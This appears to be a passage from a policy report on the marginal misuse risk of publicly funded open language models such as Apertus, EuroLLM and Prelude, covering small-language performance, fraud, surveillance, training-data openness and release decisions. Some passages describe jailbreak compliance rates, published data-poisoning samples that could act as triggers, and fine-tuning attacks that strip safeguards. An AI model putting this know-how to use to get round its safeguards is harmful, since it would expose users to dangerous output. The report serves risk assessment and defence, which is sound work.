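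EuroLLM leads in Estonian and Latvian. Gemma 4's low Estonian score may be partly a fluke, since it does better on a second Estonian test, but EuroLLM also leads that test by 5 points. In European Portuguese, the differences between Apertus, EuroLLM and the Gemma models are too small to mean much. In Finnish, Gemma 4 leads Apertus by 4 points and EuroLLM by less than 1. In Swahili, Gemma 4 leads Apertus by 14 points.

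Model size complicates the comparison, because Gemma 4 31B needs about four times as much memory as the small Apertus. Ministral 3 8B needs about as much memory as the small Apertus but scores lower in every row of the table. For someone with an old laptop, a public model may therefore be the best model available for writing in several European languages, including Finnish. This advantage disappears on a computer with enough memory for Gemma 3 12B, which scores higher in Finnish and needs only about 2 gigabytes more than the small Apertus when stored at four bits per weight.

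Writing a language well is also different from answering questions in it correctly. On a test of general knowledge in 15 languages, the small Apertus answered 59.4% of questions correctly and Qwen3.5 9B answered 74.6%. Qwen led even on the Apertus team's own questions about Switzerland, 67.9% to 64.6%. Xu and colleagues describe the gap to Qwen on multilingual and cultural tests as two or three points. That matches the median gap across the twelve tests they list, but the average is about six points because Qwen leads by much more on a few of them.

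Closed services have a smaller deficit in Romansh. In 2025, Vamvas and colleagues found that the Swiss translation service Supertext scored 68.9 for translation into Rumantsch Grischun and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.0. These scores are averages over four kinds of text. Apertus scored 65.7 on news alone, which was the easiest of the four, so it doesn't appear to lead these services. It may lead in the regional varieties. In Surmiran, for example, Gemini scored 50.1 and Apertus now scores 62.1 on news, although Google has released newer versions of Gemini since.

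### Who uses Apertus for translation

The best-documented use is in the canton of Ticino, which has decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, according to Swissinfo. The canton's migration office stands to benefit most, since it handles personal documents in many languages and needs accuracy and data protection. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy says the company often prefers Apertus for clients' translations, especially of sensitive documents or between Switzerland's four national languages.

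Ticino's choice of Apertus is weak evidence for a small-language benefit, because the canton's main language is Italian, which corporate models write well. Xu and colleagues tested a similar use, translating Swiss government texts between English, German, French and Italian. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than the small Apertus model in all twelve directions, by at most 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Ticino could also run Gemma on its own machines, so it has no strong reason to choose Apertus for translation quality or confidentiality. It may have chosen Apertus more for its documented training data and Swiss developer.

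Apertus has had more than four million downloads, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 organisations outside the project that have deployed it. Neither figure measures how often people use it in Romansh or any other small language.

### Fraud and propaganda

Fraudsters and propagandists need a model that writes well, and Apertus's lead in Romansh is in writing. A scam letter in Rumantsch Grischun could look official, because authorities use that variety. Someone posing as a neighbour would be more convincing in the local variety, and Apertus has improved most in the local varieties.

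The potential for profit is small, however. Practically all adult Romansh speakers also understand German, so a fraudster can already reach them, and millions of other people, in a language that every leading model writes well. A fraudster who wants to write in Romansh can use a commercial translation service, which cannot easily distinguish a fake letter about unpaid taxes from a real one. Fraud in Swahili could reach tens of millions of people, but a fraudster who can run Gemma gains nothing from using Apertus for it.

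Estonian and Latvian are a more serious case than Romansh because they are the national languages of two countries that border Russia and have long faced hostile propaganda. EuroLLM's lead of about 5 points could make machine-written posts in these languages a little more natural. But Gemma is already usable in both, and a state that wants to influence Estonians can hire people who speak Estonian.

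Poor fluency in a small language mainly holds back foreign groups. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to act against hate speech and misinformation in Myanmar, and it removed accounts linked to the country's military. A better model would have made the military's posts easier to write, but it already had fluent Burmese writers and a large audience. Foreign groups would gain more from such a model, though they would still need convincing accounts and some knowledge of local disputes.

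Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5's ability to write propaganda in several languages with little or moderate amounts of online text. They gave it real examples and detailed descriptions of invented people, and asked for posts, short articles, and social media biographies of journalists and technology workers. They could not get it to produce text that evaded the common free tools for detecting machine writing.

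This is limited reassurance. People rarely run posts through a detector, and a post can persuade them even if software would flag it. Xu and colleagues also do not report how often the detectors mislabel human writing in these languages, and a detector that flagged everything would have produced the same result. They did not run the test on Gemma or Qwen, so it does not measure marginal risk.

### Surveillance, moderation and fraud detection

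A government that wants to monitor a minority's messages needs software that can read the language. Existing models are much better at reading Romansh than at writing it. Vamvas and colleagues had models translate all six varieties of Romansh into German and scored the results out of 100 with xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 89 and 93. Llama 3.3 70B, a corporate open model from 2024, scored 82.8 for Rumantsch Grischun and 75.5 for Sursilvan, but only 59.2 for Sutsilvan, the smallest variety.

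Before Apertus existed, an agency could therefore have read much of what people write in Romansh. It could also have guessed from the variety of Romansh where in the canton of Graubünden the writers came from. Vamvas and colleagues used a simple classifier, far smaller than any language model, that correctly identified the variety in 68% to 86% of passages, depending on the variety.

Apertus 1.5 transcribes speech in some languages better than the open audio models in its developers' comparison. In Polish, the small version's errors amounted to 44% of words, compared with 65% for the best competitor. In Ukrainian, the large version's errors amounted to 31%, compared with 58%. With so many errors, it would still be a poor tool for monitoring telephone calls. The comparison also leaves out dedicated speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which covers both languages and has been free for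 anyone to download since 2022.

Defenders also mostly need to read the language, since a bank looking for scam messages or a platform looking for threats has to recognise harmful text in it. Corporate models could already read Romansh fairly well, so Apertus adds less to this work than to writing. It could still help indirectly, for example by writing scam messages in Surmiran that a bank with few real ones could use to train a filter.

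Filters for small languages can be built on other models too. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, also publishes SEA-Guard, a family of models for filtering unsafe text. Getting platforms to use such tools may be harder, because companies have little commercial reason to moderate a language with 50,000 speakers, even if a good free model exists.

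### Weaker safeguards in small languages

A model can be less safe in a language with few training examples. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team tested it by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (in Cyrillic script). It refused fewer requests about weapons in Serbian. In the other four languages, it consistently warned users about harmful health advice and almost always rejected a false claim that a real person had faced a lawsuit, but it did neither reliably in Serbian.

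These weaknesses matter most to ordinary users, who might get bad medical advice in their own language and believe it. Xu and colleagues judged that Apertus still did better on health advice and false accusations than other commonly used open-weight models. If they are right, switching to Apertus from one of those models makes a person somewhat safer, but it still poses a new risk to anyone who would not otherwise have used a chatbot.

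Serbian may not be typical, given the collapse in the small model's translation scores. But it is only one of about 1,800 languages, and the others may be no safer. In an automated test covering seven languages, the share of toxic continuations rose from 4.7% with the first small Apertus model to 7.9% with version 1.5. The share for Qwen3.5 9B was 3.9%.

### Adapting an existing model

A government that wants better text in a small language can adapt a strong existing model, as Portugal did with EuroLLM, instead of training one from scratch. SEA-LION's developers have done this with several different models:

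| SEA-LION version | Starting model | Developer of the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| v3.5 | Llama and Gemma 2 | Meta, Google |
| v4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus | Google, Alibaba, the Swiss team |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA |

The versions built on corporate models have done well. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the largest Qwen version, trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, a version based on Gemma 3 ranked first for Tamil and Filipino and runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Apertus is one of several options for the project, and apparently not the most popular. AI Singapore's download page, *SEA-LION v4*, shows about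 300 recent downloads for the Apertus version and about 2,900 for the most popular Qwen version.

Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. The technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the project adapted two Nemotron models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters, on 32 processors. The first stage took 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 for the larger, or about 3,700 and 6,000 processor-hours. The additional base training for the two Apertus 1.5 models took about 2 million processor-hours, over 300 times as much as the first stage for the larger Nemotron. After further fine-tuning, the smaller Nemotron's SEA-HELM score had risen from 46.1 to 51.6 and the larger one's from 49.3 to 63.4.

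Nguyen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore spent even less. They taught OLMo 2 ten languages in 180 hours on eight processors, which would cost under 12,000 dollars at commercial prices. They first compared several training mixes on a smaller model. When translating from English, it scored 24.1 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, after training on sentence pairs in English and the other language, compared with 12.5 after the same amount of training on ordinary text in each language. The finished model matched or beat existing Southeast Asian models of similar size on translation and commonsense reasoning.

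Adapting an existing model to another language has limits. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that NVIDIA's tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, and more training text cannot fully make up for that. The team also had no dedicated Filipino text for this version. A language with almost no written text would be difficult for any developer, whether they adapted a model or started from scratch.

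Romansh has enough text for an inexpensive adaptation, which seems to account for most of Apertus's lead over Gemma. Xu and colleagues machine-translated 5,000 samples of each Romansh variety into German, then trained Apertus to translate the German back into the original Romansh. These 30,000 examples made up less than 1% of the text examples used in fine-tuning, yet the team credits them with the large improvement in Romansh. The first small Apertus led Gemma 4 by an average of 6 points across the six varieties, and version 1.5 leads by 17.

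The team has published these examples, so anyone can use them to train another model. If each has about 200 tokens, one pass through all of them with Gemma 4 31B would take roughly an hour on a single processor, at the speed Xu and colleagues report for theirs. Nobody seems to have published results from such training, and Gemma might improve less than Apertus did because it was probably trained on less Romansh. But if its score in Rumantsch Grischun rose by 9.7 points, as Apertus's did between versions, it would reach 59.0, and Apertus's lead would shrink from 16.4 points to 6.7.

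Apertus would offer a smaller advantage to anyone with access to the adapted Gemma, whether translator or fraudster. Cheap adaptation therefore reduces both the marginal benefit and the marginal risk of a new public model. Fraudsters would still have the ability, since a published Gemma that writes good Romansh would be about as useful to them as Apertus. A government that only wanted better Romansh translation could probably get most of it by paying for the examples and a few hours of fine-tuning. It would need other reasons to justify the much higher cost of building Apertus. For example, Leslie Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore decided to use the model because researchers can find out exactly what data went into it.

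## What published training data and recipes add to published weights

A public model that trails on every test could still help a hostile developer if its training data or recipe contained something new, and comparing scores cannot rule this out. The defence therefore also depends on its third premise, that published data and recipes add little further risk, which the evidence so far mostly supports. Apertus and Prelude draw heavily on text and methods that others had already published, and a developer needs hundreds or thousands of processors to make full use of the rest.

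### What each published part reveals

Published training data lets researchers check whether a model has seen a particular book, a person's private details or the answers to a test. It also gives hostile developers ready-made training text, but they could already get most of it elsewhere. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS built the Apertus dataset by filtering public collections such as FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and StarCoder. A developer who does not care about consent can use the unfiltered collections and have more text than the Swiss team used.

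Filtering code lets researchers check what a team removed, for instance whether a toxicity filter also discards harmless text about minorities. The Swiss team used classifiers to score documents in nine languages for toxicity, removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language, and published the classifiers. Someone who wanted a model that writes abuse could run them and keep that 5% instead. Publishing the classifiers adds little to this risk, because the team trained them on labelled collections of toxic text that were already public.

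Published settings and training code save a developer from expensive trial and error. In small-scale tests, including a short repeat of OLMo 2's training, the Swiss team's changes to the architecture and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) made training 30–40% more efficient. If the gain held at full scale, the changes would let a developer reach the same result with about a quarter less computation. They are probably the most useful know-how in the release, though separate papers had already described the main components.

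Intermediate checkpoints let researchers see when a model picks up a fact or a prejudice. OpenEuroLLM saved one roughly every 20 billion tokens while training Prelude. A developer can also start from a checkpoint saved before the final phase of training and finish the model on different text, much as the Portuguese team redid the last phase of EuroLLM's training for Amália. A hostile developer could save most of the cost of training this way, but several companies publish stronger base models that make better starting points.

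Training logs and the reports published with them can reveal mistakes that companies rarely describe. The Swiss team tried a less precise number format that made training about 26% faster, but switched back when the model's errors rose sharply after some 300 billion tokens. The team also suspects that it set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, too low for the 70B model. Another developer could avoid both mistakes. However, DeepSeek had already explained how to train a large model in that kind of format in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, which was a better guide for developers who had read it.

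The Swiss team also traced slowdowns and crashes to a faulty graphics driver, a bug in the Linux kernel and mismatched network software. These findings would save time for anyone with the same Nvidia processors and type of network. A state that cannot buy such processors would face different faults.

Attackers can use published evaluation results to learn where a model fails. For example, the first Apertus 70B complied with 36% of harmful HarmBench requests that used human-written jailbreaks. But HarmBench is public, so attackers with the weights could run the same test themselves.

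### What others had already published

Fully open models existed well before Apertus. The Swiss team names Ai2, EleutherAI, LLM360 and BigScience as earlier developers of such models. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is an American non-profit that makes the OLMo family. On the Swiss team's own tests, an OLMo 2 model from March 2025 did much better than Apertus in English, mathematics and reasoning, with less than half the parameters:

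| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| General knowledge in 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Reasoning and following instructions (average) | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| Cultural knowledge (average) | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

A developer mainly interested in English or mathematics therefore had a better fully open recipe six months before Apertus came out. Apertus contributed more on multilingual training and was the first fully open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

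Prelude gives a hostile developer even less that is new. The consortium based the architecture on Qwen 3 and took most of the data from existing collections. According to OpenEuroLLM, these include Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, Ai2's Olmo-mix and the web collection DCLM. A developer could get this text from the same places. The consortium's main additions are its tokenizer and its selection and mix of European text.

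Chinese laboratories usually keep their training data private but publish detailed reports on their methods, and their models are stronger than the European ones. The reports also cover post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a growing source of capability gains. OpenEuroLLM has not yet released a post-trained version of Prelude. The Swiss team published the data and code for Apertus's post-training, which did not include reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The team says this method is known to improve mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek described it in January 2025. A hostile developer would probably learn more by combining Ai2's data with the Chinese laboratories' methods than by copying Apertus or Prelude.

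### Whether know-how or hardware is scarcer

A state that wants to train its own model needs both know-how and processors. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations and training Apertus 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The Swiss team's more detailed estimate for Apertus 70B is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

To convert these figures into time, assume that each processor performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Apertus ran at about this speed, since each processor handled 723 tokens a second, and 723 × 6 × 70 billion is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Assume also that renting a processor costs 3 dollars an hour:

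| | Prelude 9B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Processor-days | 21,000 | 243,000 |
| Time on 1,024 processors | 21 days | 237 days |
| Rental cost | 1.5 million dollars | 17.5 million dollars |

The result for Apertus is close to the roughly 6 million processor-hours (250,000 processor-days) that the Swiss team reports for the main run. Allowing for interruptions, the team thinks a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 processors, which would cost about 27 million dollars at the same price. The figure for Prelude is too low for the actual run, because Leonardo's processors are older and slower. Neither estimate includes salaries, failed experiments or data preparation.

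Most governments could afford the hardware to follow the Apertus recipe, but some could not get it. Buying 4,096 processors at an assumed 30,000 dollars each would cost about 123 million dollars, before the network and the building. A government under export controls would also have to obtain them without the supplier's consent, which is much harder for thousands of processors than for the sixteen it would need to run Kimi. Without the processors, it could do little with the recipe.

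In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of computation and know-how. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from training computation, release date, developer and the individual model.

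For the best models, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance. Know-how mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

Hardware was therefore the scarcer input for a state that wanted to match the best models, at least until early 2025. The balance may have shifted since, as post-training has become more important. Know-how can make a large difference to a state that wants a mid-sized model and already has a few thousand processors, so a public recipe could matter. But the Swiss team used about as much computation for Apertus as Moonshot did for the far stronger Kimi K2.5, so a state that copied the Apertus recipe would also copy an inefficient use of processors. Published recipes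 also lack some of what Mertens and colleagues count as a developer's advantage, such as high-quality private data.

Recipes also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer using the best recipe from September 2025 in December 2026 would need about nine times as much computation as one using current methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit MIRI, estimates that the annual reduction is between 16-fold and 60-fold for developers who are catching up. The old recipe would then need about 30 to 170 times as much. These estimates differ too much to put a precise figure on the loss, but a recipe that was already behind at publication is unlikely to stay useful for long.

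The state most likely to benefit from a complete recipe has a few thousand processors, little experience and a reason to distrust foreign weights, such as fear of a hidden backdoor. The recipe could save it months of work. The resulting model would be independent of foreign developers but only about as good as Apertus, and the state could have fine-tuned a better one from Alibaba for tens of thousands of dollars.

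### Research that needs open training data

Researchers who control and publish the training data can test what a model memorises, as the Apertus team did. The team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in it, repeating each between 1 and 128 times. After training, the team gave the model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. Even after 128 repetitions, the overlap was about the same as for passages the model had never seen.

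The team credits a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a complete passage. It picks them by applying a formula to the 50 preceding tokens, so identical copies of a text have the same gaps. The model still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages largely word for word, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web contains many copies of these works with small differences in formatting, so the gaps fell in different places and the model could learn the whole text.

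Someone with only the weights could discover that a model recites Shakespeare, but finding out why the protection against this failed required the training text. Other developers can now fix the problem, for example by removing near-identical copies more thoroughly.

The team also planted artificial examples to study data poisoning, in which somebody slips text into the training data to change how a model behaves. It has published these examples, so other researchers can test their effects, but attackers can read them too. If one turned out to work as a trigger, anyone could look it up and try it on an organisation that uses Apertus. The published data could then create a risk even though the model trails in ability.

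Open data also makes legal checks possible. The Swiss team looked up the crawling rules of up to two million of the largest web domains in January 2025 and applied them to pages collected since 2013. A newspaper can search the resulting dataset for its own articles, which it cannot do with the training data for Llama or Qwen. However, the team treated a site as available if it could not retrieve the site's rules, and an owner who has not opted out has not necessarily given permission. The project cites a legal assessment under Swiss law, but both people who wrote it were advisers to the project.

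### A medical model that outsiders can inspect

MeditronFO, EPFL's medical framework, is a practical test of what full openness is worth. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) combined eight public sets of medical questions with 46,469 clinical guidelines from 16 institutions, then used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write more questions, answers and patient cases. When the correct answer was already known, the model had up to eight attempts to match it. Four physicians reviewed the instructions given to the model and a sample of its output.

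The researchers used this material to fine-tune five fully open models and, for comparison, Google's Gemma 3. These are average scores on five medical tests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 31.9 | 42.7 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.6 | 58.6 |

Apertus 70B became the best fully open medical model, but it scored lower than Gemma 3 did before any medical training. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, scored 60.7. The project's data did better than Google's on open-ended questions, where an AI judge preferred the project's version of Gemma to MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons. However, the judge was worse than clinicians at telling safe answers from harmful ones.

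A hospital that cares only about test scores would therefore choose a version of Gemma. Apertus is the better choice for a hospital that needs to know what its model was trained on, since Google does not publish the training data for Gemma or MedGemma. Even with Apertus, the hospital could not check everything, because synthetic text makes up about 64% of the medical data and OpenAI has not published the training data of the model that wrote it. The physicians reviewed only three examples for each type of instruction, so they could have missed individual errors.

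Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues warn that others could also repeat the recipe without the same checks. The most likely result is a bad medical chatbot. A hostile developer could instead apply the method to a dangerous subject, but earlier papers on medical models had already described much of the method, so MeditronFO adds little to that risk.

### What openness costs

Fully open developers give up text they cannot legally share or have no permission to use. For Apertus, respecting opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

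This loss probably explains little of the model's deficit. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which the Apertus team lists among its related publications, found that respecting opt-outs did not significantly reduce performance. The experiments used models small enough for a university's budget, so the result may not hold at 70 billion parameters. The loss could also grow as more website owners opt out. Apertus's lighter post-training and its lack of licensed or undisclosed data, which practitioners blame for part of the gap, may each matter more.

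Openness also takes computing power, because a developer that wants to know everything a model was trained on may have to train it from scratch. Swissinfo reports that Apertus already uses a significant share of the available public computing power, and that people disagree about whether it should.

### Removing dangerous text before training

A model fine-tuned to refuse to discuss biological weapons may still have knowledge about them, and further training can bring it out. Earlier methods of making safeguards harder to remove usually failed within a few hundred training steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never been trained on the dangerous material would resist such further training for longer.

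The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. First, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

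The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed everything the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. Another version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that did not show the possible answers side by side. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

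To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the risky biology documents. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Each attack cost only about 100 dollars in computing, at 3 dollars a processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than 200,000 dollars on its documents and tests.

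A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood such prompting combined with further training. The study's models were also weak for their size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with the study, notes that filtering did not work for gpt-oss and may be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter for Apertus would also have to recognise dangerous text in some 1,800 languages.

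None of the filters the Swiss team describes for the first Apertus targets dangerous biology. Adding a biology filter would not affect most attackers, who could use a stronger model such as Kimi or DeepSeek. It could matter for attackers whose laptops run only small models, because the small Apertus 1.5 outscored Qwen3.5 9B on WMDP. A filter that removed that lead would strengthen the defence against these attackers, which is currently the weakest.

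Filtering the training data would not change the copies of Apertus people have already downloaded, and retraining the model only to add a filter would cost millions. Filtering adds little computation when a new model is being trained from scratch anyway. The Swiss team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027, and OpenEuroLLM is working on a larger model. Both could consider a filter, but they would first need to test how it affects the model's medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlap with the dangerous material. A filtered Apertus might therefore be a worse basis for a medical model like MeditronFO.

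Filtering training data also conflicts with full openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the text it removed, which could have served as a collection of dangerous documents. Someone could still run the code on public web text and keep what it filters out, though much of that text would be harmless. A public developer could publish the text it trained on and let only trusted auditors see what it removed. The model would then be slightly less than fully open, but researchers could still study all of its training text.

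Publishing the details of a training-data filter could do more good than using the filter on the public model's data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they filter their training data but did not say precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. If a public developer showed that filtering works in a large model without damaging its medical knowledge, companies could use the method on the stronger models that attackers prefer.

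## Repeated releases and changes in the comparison

The defence's fifth premise is that marginal risk is the right basis for deciding whether to release a model. This is sound for a single model that trails the others, because withholding it would prevent almost no harm, but not as a rule for a series of releases in which each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. The comparison with other models is also valid only for those available at the time, so a public developer has to repeat it when the available models change.

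### Two baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines a developer can choose. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by counting only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models people can already use. The defence of public models relies on a post-AI baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about a release. In the earlier example of novices in a laboratory, the public model adds 20 percentage points over a pre-AI baseline of web search alone, which indicates how dangerous such models are compared with having none. It adds nothing over a post-AI baseline that includes a better corporate model, so a government would prevent no harm by withholding the public one.

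Several AI companies have written post-AI comparisons into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found 13 organisations with such policies in October 2025, and at least six of them referred in some way to competitors' models:

| Company | What its policy said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
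| OpenAI | It may do the same if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, but must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | It may protect a model's weights less strictly if similar models with weaker security are publicly available |
| Meta | Its critical threshold covers only harm that would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
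| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The company broadened the clause in October 2024.

Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. A trailing public model is unlikely to start one, since the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses apply only when another developer's model has become dangerously capable. But one could start if a public model led in a dangerous field, because companies could cite it to justify relaxing their own safeguards. The formula for marginal risk omits this effect, so it would understate the risk of releasing a leading model.

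### How small increases accumulate

Suppose the total risk from misuse of AI is 100, and a regulator approves any release that raises the current total by no more than 5%. Ten releases that each add the full 5% would raise the total to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, even though the regulator never approved an increase of more than 5%. A regulator who had set a limit of 130 at the start would have refused the sixth release, which takes the total from about 128 to about 134.

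Developers can also split a large increase into smaller ones. A model that raised the total by 10% would fail the regulator's test, but two models released a few months apart could reach the same level in steps of 5%. Ten companies that each publish one model a year can raise the total as much in one year as a single company would in ten.

Tse and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk but warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice its water heating up.

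The best available model can change quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that in September 2026 Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had thought it too dangerous for general release. On a post-AI baseline, another company could have released an equally capable model in October and truthfully reported that it added no marginal risk.

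### Whether a trailing model takes part

Risk accumulates over repeated releases only if each release adds some. If Apertus, Amália and Prelude trail corporate open models on every task for every actor, none of them adds to the risk of misuse, and ten such releases would leave it unchanged. The objection that small risks accumulate is much stronger against Moonshot AI or Z.AI, whose models set new records among open models, than against a public developer two years behind them.

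The public models do not trail everywhere, however. The small Apertus 1.5 outscored Qwen3.5 9B on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Suppose that the next small Qwen scores 60 and the next small Apertus 66:

| Model | Score | Increase in the best score for a small computer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46 | Starting point |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 54 | 8 |
| Next small Qwen (invented) | 60 | 6 |
| Next small Apertus (invented) | 66 | 6 |

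Here the steps from public models add up to 14 of the 20 points, but this overstates their lasting effect. Without any Apertus model, the best score would still have reached 60, so the two releases together leave it 6 points higher. The first release also gave people with old laptops a higher-scoring model sooner.

The chance of making at least one mistake also grows with each release. The Apertus team promises new weights at least twice a year, or at least ten releases in five years. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the new version adds nothing, the chance of at least one mistake in ten comparisons is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure is probably lower, because a team that reuses its tests will tend to repeat the same mistakes. But reusing tests also means that a dangerous ability missed once could go unnoticed for years.

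Accidents also add up whether or not a model trails, since they depend on how many people use it.

### Two equally capable models

Two public models might each score 60 on a dangerous task when the best other tool scores 40. Each model's marginal risk is zero as long as the other is available, so each developer is right that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing. But the best score would fall by 20 points if neither model existed, so the pair may still be harmful.

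The result depends on which decision an assessor examines. If A is already public, the figure is 60 whether or not B's developer releases it. If both models are still unpublished and the two governments can talk, they can choose between 60 and 40, and they should assess the releases together. They have to do this before either model is released, because neither government can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

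The example works only because A and B are the best tools for the task. If a corporate open model scores 80, the best available score will still be 80 even if the governments withhold both A and B. Europe's public models similarly trail corporate open models in general reasoning and hacking.

Publicly funded models outperform corporate open models in some languages, but even there, assessing the public models together makes little difference. In the Apertus team's test of translation into Estonian, EuroLLM 22B came first, followed by the small Apertus model and then Gemma 3. Removing Apertus would leave the best score unchanged, removing EuroLLM would lower it by 5.1 points, and removing both would lower it by 5.7. Assessing the two public models together therefore adds only 0.6 points to the result for EuroLLM alone.

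The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides responsibility among participants by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could have arrived. It assigns 10 points each to A and B. If a corporate model scores 80, a public model 60 and the best other tool 40, it assigns 30 points to the corporate model and 10 to the public one. Such shares might be a fair basis for blame or compensation, as with the asbestos mines. They are a poor guide to a release decision, because the public model's share is 10 points, but if a government withheld it, the best score would still be 80.

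### The case against using marginal risk at all

Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk outright. They argue that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of leaking a pandemic virus should not be excused just because another laboratory is equally careless. They think AI developers should agree not to build unacceptably dangerous systems instead of measuring how little risk each system adds.

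The laboratory example supports the use of marginal risk. Two careless laboratories have a 1.99% chance of a leak each month, so the second adds almost one percentage point, which is enough to reject it on marginal risk. Releasing a trailing model is different because it does not increase the chance of success for a criminal who already has a better one.

The best reply to the critics is that fraudsters could still have used Qwen if Portugal had kept Amália private. Someone who thinks Portugal should have withheld Amália must either name another benefit of withholding it, such as setting an example, or hold that supplying a possible tool for crime is wrong whatever the consequences.

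An assessor can count the example a decision sets for other developers as one of its effects. If withholding Apertus made Moonshot more likely to withhold Kimi, the benefit could be large. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 while the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, so the company seems unlikely to follow a Swiss university's example.

The critics' argument is stronger when applied to governments than to individual developers. A government can regulate companies, negotiate with other states and pay for defences, all of which partly determine the total risk. Low marginal risk can justify publishing Apertus, but it does not show that the risk from open models as a whole is acceptable.

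### If companies stop publishing weights

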